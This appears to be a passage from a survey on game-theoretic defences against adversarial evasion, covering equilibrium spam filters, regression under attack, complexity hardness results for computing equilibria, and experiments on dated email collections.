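Every method so far assumes that the attacker has a single best response, or at least that all the attacker's best responses affect the defender equally. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, argue that this assumption makes the attacker weaker than a real one. They had already dropped it for classifiers in a 2024 paper with Coniglio and Kunc, which also dropped the assumption that the attacker's problem is convex. Their 2025 model extends the approach to regression, where the attacker might be a house seller who misreports a property's details to raise its valuation.

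The training data consist of $n$ fixed rows and $m$ rows that the attacker can alter. Each altered row must keep a cosine similarity of at least $\delta$ with the original. This similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. The constraint replaces a penalty for transforming the data. The defender minimises the sum of its average squared errors on the fixed and altered rows, assuming that an attacker with several best responses chooses the one that is worst for the defender.

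Benfield and colleagues convert the first-order conditions for this program into a system of equations. Some of these conditions require two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to be non-negative and at least one of them to be zero. This holds exactly when $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}-(a+b)=0$, so that equation can replace each such condition. The system has $m$ more equations than unknowns, and they use the Levenberg–Marquardt method, a standard procedure for least-squares problems, to search for values that violate the equations as little as possible.

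An exact solution of the system may not be a local optimum, and a local optimum is guaranteed to satisfy the conditions only under further technical assumptions. One condition requires the slope of the defender's cost to be zero when the altered data is held fixed, as a defender would treat it in a simultaneous game. The Stackelberg weight of the one-message game therefore does not satisfy this condition.

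Pessimism also matters less in the regression model than the model's design suggests. The attacker has many best responses, but the defender's error depends only on the prediction $w^\top x'$. When $\delta$ is positive, the permitted versions of a row form a cone, and their predictions form an interval in which only one value is closest to the attacker's target. All the tied responses therefore give the defender the same error, and the optimistic program has the same solutions as the pessimistic one.

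The similarity limit also does not keep the altered data plausible. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an attacker can double every feature of a house and keep a similarity of 1. If the prediction and the target are both positive, the attacker can reach the target exactly by rescaling the row. The defender's error on that row is then the same for all weights that give a positive prediction, so the row does not affect which of those weights is best.

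Benfield and colleagues tested the model on 4,898 wines with 11 features and 414 houses with 6. They altered 10% of the test inputs, aiming for labels two standard deviations too high. They compared the model with ordinary linear regression and a regression version of Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model. The new model had the lowest error at its best settings, which were $\delta=0.95$ with only one alterable row for the wines and two for the houses. With many alterable rows, its error rose to about that of ordinary regression. Because the defender averages the alterable and fixed rows separately, a single alterable wine counts as much as all the fixed ones together, so the result may depend heavily on which wine is alterable. The problem with rescaling also makes it unclear what produces the improvement.

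The model shows the attack in the original features. The feature that changed most was residual sugar in the wine data and distance to the nearest metro station in the housing data. Benfield and colleagues interpret a small change, such as the one in chlorides, as a sign that the feature is vulnerable, because so little was enough to mislead the model. It may equally mean that the model gives the feature little weight, so the attacker has no reason to change it.

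### Choosing a method and detecting a bad solution

| Game | Method | What the theory guarantees | Sizes and times in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared losses, squared distance, no defender regulariser | Least squares on a sphere | Global optimum, which an eigenvalue test can confirm | 15,000 inputs, 30,000 sparse features: about 1 second |
| Linear attacker loss, squared distance | SVM with uneven margins | Global optimum if the regularisers are strong enough | Up to 3,200 emails |
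| Other smooth convex attacker loss, squared distance | Sequential quadratic programming | A point satisfying the first-order conditions | Up to 3,200 emails |
| Smooth costs, one best response but no formula for it | Gradient descent through a simulated attack | An accurate attack if the simulation is long enough | 3,263 inputs, 11 features: about 2 minutes |
| Hard limits or tied responses | Pessimistic program with Levenberg–Marquardt | No guarantee of even a local optimum | 4,898 wines, best with one alterable row |

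A defender without a global guarantee has to look for signs that its solver has stopped in the wrong place. The one-message game shows several of them when $\gamma=6.25$ and $\rho=0.001$. Simple descent on the defender's cost ends at one of three weights, depending on where it starts:

| Starting weight | Final weight | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $-2.5$ | $-19.8$ | 2.11 |
| Between about $-2.5$ and 2.55 | 1.24 | 0.0016 |
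| Above about 2.55 | 4.69 | 0.023 |

The first result is easy to reject, because a filter with zero weight has a loss of only 1. The defender can reject the third by comparing it with ordinary training. A filter trained without regard to the attacker has a weight of about 1.0, and its loss under attack is 0.020, lower than that of the third result. If the descent starts from this ordinary filter and only moves downhill, it cannot end with a higher loss than the ordinary filter has. In this game, starting there also leads to the best solution.

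Random restarts also help if their starting points are far apart. With squared losses, the defender can get firmer evidence by solving the game globally without its regulariser. Adding the regulariser can only raise the defender's objective, so this solution gives a lower bound on the regularised game's minimum. Here the bound is 0, so the solution found, with an objective of 0.0016, is at most 0.0016 above that minimum.

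Finally, the defender should recompute the attack on the finished filter with a separate solver and a longer run. If the defender's loss rises, the first solver missed a stronger attack, and the filter was optimized against a weaker one than it will face.

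## Why there is no general method for arbitrary players and utilities

The solvers described so far all depend on special structure, such as losses with equal curvature or a squared-distance transformation cost. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that accepts arbitrary cost functions for both players and returns an equilibrium. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length (polynomial time). The four separate obstacles are the number of possible actions, the freedom to give the players any utilities, the leader's need to anticipate the follower, and the form of the transformation cost.

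The results use two terms from complexity theory. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for the same combinatorial reason that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. The hardest problems in this class are called PPAD-complete.

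The standard PPAD problem gives the start of one path in an enormous network of one-way paths and loops, and the task is to find another endpoint. The path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that finding a Nash equilibrium cannot be NP-complete, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

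### Too many actions to list

With $d$ yes/no features, a message can take $2^d$ forms. A filter labels each form as spam or honest, so there are $2^{2^d}$ possible filters. Ten features give 1,024 forms and $2^{1024}$ filters, a number with 309 digits. An attacker who chooses a replacement for every form has $1024^{1024}$ options.

Linear programming finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of the payoff matrix. But a matrix with a row for each of $2^{1024}$ filters is too large to write down, so this method doesn't help there.

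But a game can be huge and still have a short description. Linear filters can classify the 1,024 forms in fewer than $10^{24}$ different ways, and the defender doesn't have to list these, because ten weights and a threshold describe any linear filter. If the defender's loss is convex in these eleven numbers, it can search by adjusting them step by step to reduce the loss. However, the best filter may not be linear.

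### Arbitrary utilities in a finite game

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when the game is small enough to write down as two tables of payoffs, one for each player. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved PPAD-completeness for games with four players, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) gives the full proof and a stronger result about approximation. In a game with $n$ actions per player and payoffs on a fixed scale, it is PPAD-complete even to find a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can gain more than $n^{-c}$ by deviating, for any constant $c>0$.

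The theorem does not rule out coarser approximations. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta that takes $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ steps to find strategies where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. For fixed $\varepsilon$, this is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the bound on the exponent. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Rubinstein later ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm for sufficiently small constant $\varepsilon$, under suitable complexity assumptions.

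The result also shows that convexity alone does not make a prediction game easy to solve. In a finite game, each player's expected loss is linear in its own probabilities, and therefore convex, yet finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The algorithms of Brückner and colleagues work because their conditions for uniqueness make the players' combined gradient strictly monotone, which is a much stronger requirement than convexity.

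A defender that wants to play a Nash equilibrium also needs to know that it is the only one. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding whether a finite two-player game has a unique Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. Their result concerns games in general, so a theorem can still guarantee uniqueness for a particular family, as one does for Nash logistic regression.

### Continuous actions without convexity

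Even zero-sum games are hard when the actions are continuous and the costs are not convex. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a simple example. One player picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $(x-y)^2$, and the other picks $y$ in the same range to maximise it. If the first player is a defender and the second an attacker, the attacker always wants to move away and the defender always wants to follow, so no pair of pure strategies is stable. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that, for games with continuous actions and non-convex costs, it is NP-hard in general to decide whether even an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies exists.

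They therefore study local equilibria, in which neither player can improve by more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. At least one always exists when $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, where $L$ limits how fast the slopes can change, but it may be a poor solution. In the example, $x=y=\tfrac12$ is a local equilibrium because an attacker who moves by 0.1 gains only 0.01. Moving all the way to 0 or 1, however, would gain the attacker 0.25.

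Finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the rules may link the two players' actions, for example by requiring $x$ and $y$ to stay close together. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to $L/\varepsilon$. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that if the two players face different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the objective is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's action when the other's is fixed.

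In a prediction game, the constraints on the two players are usually separate, since the weights a provider may choose do not normally depend on what a spammer writes. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) settled this open case by proving that it is PPAD-hard too. Earlier proofs for general games had one player imitate the other. In a zero-sum game the imitated player would move away from the imitator, which linked constraints had prevented. The new proof instead uses an objective in which every local equilibrium gives a solution to one of two PPAD-hard problems. The solution is to a problem about a logical circuit if the players' variables reproduce that circuit correctly, and otherwise to a variational inequality built into the objective.

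Three more results followed within months:

- PPAD-hardness is conditional, since somebody might still find a polynomial-time algorithm for the whole class. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, remove the condition for algorithms that learn about the objective only by asking for its value and slope at chosen points. The number of questions must grow exponentially with the number of variables, even at moderate accuracy.
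- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic objectives, even when no variable is squared and each occurs in at most three terms. The hardness therefore does not come from exotic functions.
- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, consider players who each choose a single number. They prove the problem hard for CLS, a class within PPAD that includes finding the resting points of gradient descent. This rules out, unless all of CLS is easy, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of correct digits. It does not rule out a search over a fine grid, which finds a solution of moderate accuracy.

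Zero-sum games are a special case of games with arbitrary utilities, so a general method would have to overcome these hardness results too. But the results require an objective that is neither convex for the minimiser nor concave for the maximiser. With a linear filter and a convex loss, the defender's cost is convex in the weights. If the curvature condition fails for only one player, and neither player's constraints depend on the other's choice, known algorithms find a local solution in a number of queries polynomial in the number of variables and $1/\varepsilon$. A defender that uses a neural network generally loses this advantage, because its cost is generally not convex in the weights.

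### Anticipating the follower

If the defender commits to a model first, the game doesn't need a unique Nash equilibrium, but the defender must solve a bilevel program. Brückner and Scheffer note that such programs are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, a result Jeroslow proved in 1985.

A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. The leader chooses numbers $w_1,\dots,w_d$ between 0 and 1 that satisfy some linear constraints. The follower then chooses $z_1,\dots,z_d$ to maximise their sum, subject to

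$$z_i\le w_i,\qquad z_i\le 1-w_i .$$

The follower's best choice is $z_i=\min(w_i,\,1-w_i)$, which is zero only if $w_i$ is 0 or 1. Suppose the leader minimises the sum of the $z_i$. The minimum is zero exactly when the leader's constraints have a solution made up of zeros and ones, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. Both players' objectives and constraints are linear, but the follower's response has a corner at $w_i=\tfrac12$, and the sum the leader minimises is not convex in $w$.

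In this construction, the leader's action changes the follower's options. If it could not, and both players' objectives were linear, the follower's best choice would not depend on the leader. In Brückner and Scheffer's game, the filter changes the attacker's costs but not the messages it can send, so the linear result does not directly cover their game. The result does rule out an efficient solver for all bilevel programs, unless P = NP.

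Finite games are easier if the leader may randomise. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that a leader facing one follower with known payoffs can find its best mixed strategy in polynomial time. For each of the follower's actions, the leader solves a linear program to find the mixed strategy with the lowest loss among those that make this action a best response. It then picks the best of these strategies.

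The bank that divides its checks between cards and transfers needs two such programs. If the bank wants the fraudster to choose cards, it can check at most half of the card payments, and its lowest loss is 2. If it wants the fraudster to choose transfers, it must check at least half, and its lowest loss is 0.5. The second loss is lower, so the bank checks exactly half. The optimistic bank did the same, because both methods assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

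Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that the problem becomes NP-hard when the follower may be one of several types with different payoffs and the leader knows only how likely each type is. The same method still works in principle, but the leader has to solve a linear program for every combination of the types' responses. Ten types with ten actions each require ten billion programs. Two or three types are still manageable, so the theorem matters mainly when a defender faces many kinds of attacker.

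A leader may also have to predict facts that the follower already knows. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ranger who forecasts where elephants are and plans patrols against poachers who can see the elephants. The paper proves that a more accurate forecast can leave the ranger worse off, and that in some games even a perfectly accurate forecast is not the best one to plan with.

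Handina and colleagues call this hardness, but it is a mismatch between accuracy and payoff, which implies nothing about computing time. Their setting also differs from a prediction game, because the patrols do not move the elephants, whereas a filter changes the messages it receives. One of their theorems is still relevant to the numerical methods for Stackelberg games. It covers a class of games with $N$ actions per player and shows that at least a certain share of the leader's mixed strategies lie within a distance $1/(2N)$ of one that provokes a different response. This lower bound rises from about 35% at $N=2$ towards 51% as $N$ grows. A small error in the leader's strategy can therefore change the attack completely.

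### The price of manipulation

Whether the defender can find a good filter also depends on how much each change costs the attacker. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a Stackelberg game in which the defender publishes a classifier and each person then decides whether to alter their data to be accepted. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection $-1$, so a person who would be rejected alters their data only if the change costs less than 2. The defender wants its decisions to be correct for people's original data.

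Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for separable costs, which have the form

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$$

for a change from $x$ to $y$. Each state has a price that does not depend on how the person reached it. Their example is a school that has noticed that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses this to select pupils, parents can buy books.

Separability reduces the problem to one dimension. Let $s$ be the lowest value of $c_2$ among the inputs that the classifier accepts. A person can gain by getting accepted if $s-c_1(x)<2$. Assuming that leaving an input unchanged costs nothing, the people who end up accepted are therefore exactly those with $c_1(x)>s-2$, however complicated the classifier is. The defender only has to choose a threshold on $c_1$, which it can do by sorting the training examples and trying every cut. For example, if each book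 costs 0.04, a family will buy up to 49 of them, so a school that wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books should ask for 150.

The algorithm comes close to the best achievable accuracy even when the original classification rule is too complex to learn efficiently. It also works when the cost is the minimum of $k$ separable costs, but its running time then grows exponentially with $k$. Any cost on a finite set of inputs can be written this way, but $k$ may be as large as the number of inputs.

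Hardt and colleagues prove a negative result for general costs. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for a certain class of distance functions always comes within $1/|X|^\eta$ of the best achievable accuracy, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs and $\eta>0$ is any constant. This margin shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so the result doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that always comes within, say, one percentage point. Squared distance isn't separable, so the positive result for separable costs doesn't cover the games of Brückner and Scheffer. The negative result doesn't show that those games are hard either, as the exact solution for squared losses confirms.

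What people want from the classifier matters as well. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, let each input have its own preference for one label over the other and look for the linear classifier with the fewest training errors after manipulation. If the same change costs the same for every input, they can solve the problem in polynomial time whenever those who should be rejected want acceptance more than those who should be accepted. With arbitrary preferences it is NP-hard. (The easy cases must be ones in which some linear classifier makes no errors, because minimising errors is NP-hard for linear classifiers even when nobody manipulates anything.)

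In email, this condition would mean that every spammer values delivery more than any honest sender does. A bank sending an important statement may well value delivery more than some spammers do, which would break the condition. Honest senders with a lot at stake therefore move the defender's problem from the easy class to one that contains hard cases. Sundaram and colleagues prove hardness only for minimising the number of errors, so their result does not rule out efficient methods that use a smooth loss instead.

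They also ask how much data the defender needs. If a change costs the same for every input, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. If the cost can vary between inputs without restriction, their measure of complexity is infinite even with two features, so it puts no limit on the data needed. Separable costs also vary between inputs, but their structure keeps the measure at 2 or below.

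When features are discrete, the attacker's choice of changes can also be hard to compute. Suppose a spammer has to lower a linear filter's score by 10. One word lowers the score by 6 and the spammer's utility by 5, and two others each lower the score by 5 and utility by 4.5. The first word gives the largest score reduction per unit of utility lost, but using it with one of the others loses 9.5 in total, while using the other two together loses 9. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. It is usually manageable in practice because the spammer can round the scores to whole units and use a standard algorithm, which takes a number of steps proportional to the number of words times the required reduction. If every word lowers utility by the same amount, the spammer can take the most effective words first.

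Finding even one message that gets past a neural network or a large collection of decision trees is NP-hard in general, because such a filter can encode any logical formula. The defender therefore cannot be sure of computing the attacker's best response. But spammers have the same difficulty, so a defender who assumes a perfect response may prepare for an attack that nobody can find.

### What defenders do instead

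Many defenders restrict the losses and costs until a theorem applies. This gives the strongest guarantees (a unique Nash equilibrium or a globally optimal commitment), but only for the simplified game. The real attacker's costs are hard to estimate, and if they differ from the assumed costs, the guarantee does not carry over.

Other methods keep realistic costs but find only an approximate or local equilibrium. An approximate equilibrium limits what either player could gain by deviating, but it may be far from every exact equilibrium. A local guarantee is weaker, because it rules out only gains from small changes in strategy. For example, the method of Niu and colleagues guarantees only a point where the leader's cost is nearly flat, and a much better commitment may exist.

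The double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, deals with games that are too large to write down. It works as follows:

1. Give each player a few actions and solve this small game for an equilibrium in mixed strategies.
2. For each player, find the best response to the opponent's mixed strategy among all actions of the full game.
3. Add these responses to the small game and solve it again. Stop when neither player has a response that improves on its current result.

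In the game with cost $(x-y)^2$, the method can start with $x=0$ and $y=0$. The attacker's best response is $y=1$, and the defender then adds $x=1$ to match it. In the game with two actions each, both players choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the defender's expected cost is $\tfrac12$. The defender's best response to the attacker's mix is $x=\tfrac12$, which lowers the cost to $\tfrac14$. After adding it, the defender always plays $\tfrac12$, the attacker still chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither can improve. The method has found a mixed equilibrium using five actions, in a game with infinitely many actions and no pure-strategy equilibrium.

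In a finite zero-sum game, the method always ends at an exact equilibrium, and it gives bounds on the equilibrium cost along the way. Before the last step of the example, the defender knew that the attacker could not push the defender's cost above $\tfrac12$, and that no defender strategy could bring it below $\tfrac14$ against the attacker's current strategy, so the equilibrium cost had to lie between the two.

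The method has no useful limit on the number of rounds, however, and in the worst case it adds every action. It also needs exact best responses, which may be NP-hard to find. If the attacker's search misses a strong attack, the method can stop too early. In a general-sum game it still ends at a Nash equilibrium, but each small game is harder to solve, and the equilibrium may be one of several.

### Hard cases and typical cases

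These hardness theorems are all worst-case results. They show that any efficient algorithm must fail on some games, and the proofs build such games from logical circuits or long paths. A game defined by a spam filter's training data need not resemble these constructions.

A method that is slow in the worst case can still work well in practice. The best-known example is the simplex method for linear programming, since almost all known versions take exponential time on specially constructed problems. Finite games show a similar gap. According to Chen and colleagues, Bárány, Vempala and Vetta proved that two-player games with random payoffs can be solved in polynomial time.

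Small random changes to a difficult problem make the simplex method fast on average, which helps explain its success. Chen and colleagues prove that small random changes to a game's payoffs do not make Nash equilibria similarly easy to find, unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient randomised algorithm. Games based on real spam and fraud data are neither random nor designed to encode circuits, so these theorems do not establish how hard they are to solve.

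*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) uses spam data from earlier work by Hardt and colleagues to test a method for general convex manipulation costs. An ordinary classifier was 81% accurate on unaltered data and about 54% accurate once people could respond to it. Guessing would have scored 50%. The new method reached about 80% when squared distance made up at least a fifth of the manipulation cost. In that test, the method was given the true cost function.

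## Spam filtering: how equilibrium filters perform

Experiments are needed to tell whether an equilibrium filter catches more spam than an ordinary one, because hardness theorems do not settle it. Brückner and Scheffer tested their Stackelberg filters on four email collections in 2011, and Brückner and colleagues tested the Nash filters on the same collections in 2012. The data are old, with the newest message dating from April 2010, but papers from 2024 and 2025 still compare new methods with the 2011 filter.

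### Training on old mail and testing on later mail

| Collection | Emails | Distinct words | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| Private | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

The mailing-list collection combines public messages with spam from a spam trap, an address that exists only to attract spam. The private collection holds newsletters and the researchers' own mail. TREC 2007 is a public test set from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

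Both papers follow much the same procedure, which would suit any domain with dated records:

1. Sort the emails by date and take training data only from the oldest 4,000. (In 2012, the older half supplied the training data and the newer half served for choosing settings.)
2. Draw 200 spam and 200 honest messages at random and train every method on them. Repeat this to get 20 versions of each filter.
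3. Cut all the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and compute each filter's F-measure on each block.
4. Compare every pair of methods on every block with a paired t-test across the 20 versions. A method scores a win if its F-measure is higher and the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The usual random split into training and test data would put some later spam into the training set, so the filter would appear to perform better than it would in use.

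The features are simple. Each email becomes a list of zeros and ones that records which words occur in it, but not how often.

### Results with and without an attack

Before testing on later mail, Brückner and colleagues ran an experiment in which they controlled the attack. They trained an ordinary filter and a Nash filter on 400 emails, then tested both on 400 others from the same period. They either left the test emails alone or rewrote them with the attacker's equilibrium action. The table gives average F-measures over 100 repetitions for logistic regression.

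| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the attack lowers the score of ordinary logistic regression from 0.957 to 0.912, while the Nash filter scores about the same with or without the attack. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, a score of 0.957 corresponds to about 17 errors in 400 emails, 0.925 to about 30, and 0.912 to about 35.

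The Nash filter does worse when nobody attacks. On the provider's mail, it lowers the F-measure by 0.033 without an attack and raises it by 0.013 under attack. It therefore raises the average F-measure only if the probability of an attack exceeds $0.033/(0.033+0.013)$, or about 72%. The threshold is about 65% for the private mail and about 14% for the other two collections.

The Nash SVM gives up less performance when there is no attack. On the provider's mail, it scores 0.939 with or without an attack, while the ordinary SVM scores 0.955 without one and 0.928 with one. The Nash SVM therefore has the higher expected score if the chance of an attack is above about 59%. On TREC 2007, it scores slightly higher than the ordinary SVM even without an attack, at 0.981 against 0.979.

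Brückner and colleagues call this setting semi-artificial because they cannot be certain that real spammers play a Nash equilibrium. The simulated attacker has exactly the cost function that the Nash filter assumes, which favours that filter. But the attacker prepares for the Nash filter and never sees the ordinary one, so an attacker who could read the ordinary filter might do it more damage than the table shows.

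### Wins and losses on later mail

Four collections with 20 blocks each give 80 comparisons for every pair of methods. The table lists significant wins and losses, and the other comparisons showed no significant difference. The SVM for invariances trains on the worst permitted version of each email.

| Filter | Against ordinary SVM | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against SVM for invariances | Against Nash logistic regression |
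|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression (2011 test) | 72–0 | 72–0 | 40–6 | |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss (2011) | 69–6 | 57–5 | 30–18 | 16–14 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss (2011) | 54–6 | 48–6 | 23–20 | 17–33 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss (2011) | 50–8 | 29–0 | 10–39 | 2–57 |
| Nash logistic regression (2012 test) | 57–8 | 59–5 | 57–5 | |
| Nash SVM (2012) | 65–2 | 71–2 | 57–3 | 30–22 |

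Every equilibrium filter beat both ordinary methods far more often than it lost to them. The worst-case (minimax) filter was the weakest of the equilibrium filters. It lost 48 comparisons to the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss and won 9, which supports the view that minimax filters are built for attacks that spammers have no reason to make.

The choice between Nash and Stackelberg mattered much less. Brückner and Scheffer emphasise that their logistic Stackelberg filter won more often than it lost against every other method, but its margin over the Nash filter was only 16 to 14. Across all six opponents, the Nash filter had 288 wins and 41 losses, while the Stackelberg filter had 243 and 62. The Nash filter also never lost to an ordinary method in that test. If the two filters had been equally good on every block, about four differences would still have been significant by chance under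 the t-test. There were 30, so each filter was probably better in some periods.

Win counts depend heavily on how the researchers tune the methods. In the 2011 paper, ordinary logistic regression beat the ordinary SVM 44 times and lost 6 times. In the 2012 paper, on the same collections, it won 2 times and lost 40. The 2011 paper chose settings by cross-validation within the 400 training emails, while the 2012 paper used newer emails. The equilibrium filters came out ahead of both ordinary methods in both papers, so that result is more reliable than the ranking of the ordinary methods. Win counts also don't show how large the differences were.

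The game-theoretic filters gained little on TREC 2007. Both papers attribute this to the collection covering only three months, which left little time for spam to change.

The advantage also shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 emails. More mail from the same old period does not show what spammers will do later, so it should not reduce the value of anticipating them. Part of the gain at 400 emails may therefore come from making better use of a small sample. A provider with millions of labelled messages should expect less benefit than the win counts suggest.

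### What the equilibrium attacker does to an email

Brückner and colleagues counted how many words the attacker adds and deletes per message in equilibrium.

| Collection | Filter | Spam: added | Spam: deleted | Honest: added | Honest: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | Nash logistic regression | 22.5 | 31.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| | Nash SVM | 17.9 | 23.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mailing lists | Nash logistic regression | 8.6 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
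| | Nash SVM | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Private | Nash logistic regression | 24.3 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| | Nash SVM | 15.6 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TREC 2007 | Nash logistic regression | 15.0 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | Nash SVM | 11.1 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The attacker rewrites spam heavily but barely changes honest mail. As in the Stackelberg game with logistic loss, this is because the attacker's loss flattens out at low scores, which most honest mail already has. In the Nash SVM, the attacker's loss is exactly flat below a certain score, so the attacker does not change honest messages that score below that point.

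The attacker both adds and deletes words because it moves messages along the weight vector towards lower scores. This reduces every word with a positive weight, which is typical of spam, and increases every word with a negative weight, which is typical of honest mail. By contrast, the worst-case attacker in the SVM for invariances could only delete words, up to 25 per spam message, and it deleted 23.9 to 24.8 on average.

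The Stackelberg attacker behaves similarly. At $\rho_a=4$ it made 14.6 additions and 17.6 deletions per spam message, and 1.4 and 1.6 per honest message. At $\rho_a=16$ it made 9.9 additions and 11.6 deletions per spam message, and 0.3 of each per honest message. At $\rho_a=64$ the changes to honest mail rounded to 0.0, while spam still had 7.1 additions and 8.7 deletions. At $\rho_a=1024$ spam had only 0.8 additions and 0.9 deletions. Brückner and Scheffer describe the number of changes as inversely proportional to $\rho_a$, but a 256-fold increase in $\rho_a$ reduced the changes to spam only about 19-fold. When $\rho_a$ is small, edits are lightly penalized, and the attacker soon pushes the score down to where the loss is nearly flat and further edits gain it little.

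These counts add up changes in the features, so raising ten words by a tenth each counts as one addition. The theory allows such fractional changes, so the 22.5 additions on the provider's mail may not correspond to 22 words that a spammer could type. The result that most honest senders do not write with filters in mind comes from the researchers' choice of loss function, not from observing real senders. It is still realistic, although Brückner and colleagues mention newsletters as a likely exception.

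### Estimating what rewriting costs the attacker

The number of edits depends on $\rho_a$, which a defender has to choose. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from data. They trained Nash logistic regression on samples from the oldest 2,000 emails and tested many values of $\rho_d$ and $\rho_a$ on the next 2,000. They hoped that spam had changed enough between the two sets to show how much spammers would alter their emails.

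Tuning on the newer emails worked for the defender's parameter, $\rho_d$. For a fixed $\rho_a$, the value of $\rho_d$ that did best on these emails was close to the best value for the later test mail in all four collections. But the attacker's parameter, $\rho_a$, had almost no effect on the F-measure on the newer emails, though it mattered on the test mail. Brückner and colleagues conclude that $\rho_a$ is difficult to estimate without labelled future data or other knowledge of the attacker. In every collection, they used $\rho_a=8$ for Nash logistic regression and $\rho_a=2$ for the Nash SVM, because these values generally did best on the newer emails.

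The short time between the two sets probably contributed to the failure, because spammers had little time to react. If mail arrived at a steady rate, 2,000 emails cover about 12 days at the provider and two to three days in TREC 2007. A defender with several years of dated mail could leave a longer gap, but would then be estimating the costs spammers faced some time ago.

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) deals with another form of the same problem. Like the regression model from the same group, it requires the attacker's changed data to keep a minimum cosine similarity $\delta$ to the original, but it measures similarity on vectors from BERT, a language model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. In a small example, rewording a spam message with synonyms gave a similarity of 0.992, while replacing it with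 random letters gave 0.735. The random letters evaded the filter better, so an attacker without limits would have chosen them even though the message would no longer sell anything. Setting $\delta$ to 0.9 rules out this replacement.

This describes spam better than squared distance between word lists does, because a spammer can replace many words and keep the message. However, the defender still has to estimate $\delta$. Benfield and colleagues note that a defender who had both the original and the altered version of past attacks could measure their similarity and set $\delta$ accordingly, but that defenders are unlikely to have all previous versions of a spam email. They suggest trying many values and keeping the best. That again requires labelled mail from after the attack, which Brückner and colleagues lacked.

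### Other reasons why later mail differs

Success on later mail is only indirect evidence that a filter has anticipated spammers, because email also changes for other reasons. People discuss new topics and subscribe to new newsletters, and spammers advertise new products whether or not a filter blocked the old ones. A filter that relies less on individual words may handle all these changes better. The small gains on TREC 2007 could fit either anticipation of spammers or better handling of change in general, since three months leave little time for any kind of change.

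The spammers in these collections also wrote their messages to get past the filters providers used between 1999 and 2010, not the filters in the test. The forward comparisons therefore measure how well an equilibrium filter handles mail that evolved in response to other filters. They cannot show how spammers would have responded to the equilibrium filter.

The researchers also did not retrain any filter during the test, which ran for almost three years on the provider's mail and about seven on the mailing lists. Real providers retrain often, and Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that retraining was effective against the word-adding attacks they studied. An ordinary filter retrained on fresh data every week would be harder for an equilibrium filter to beat than one left unchanged since 2007.

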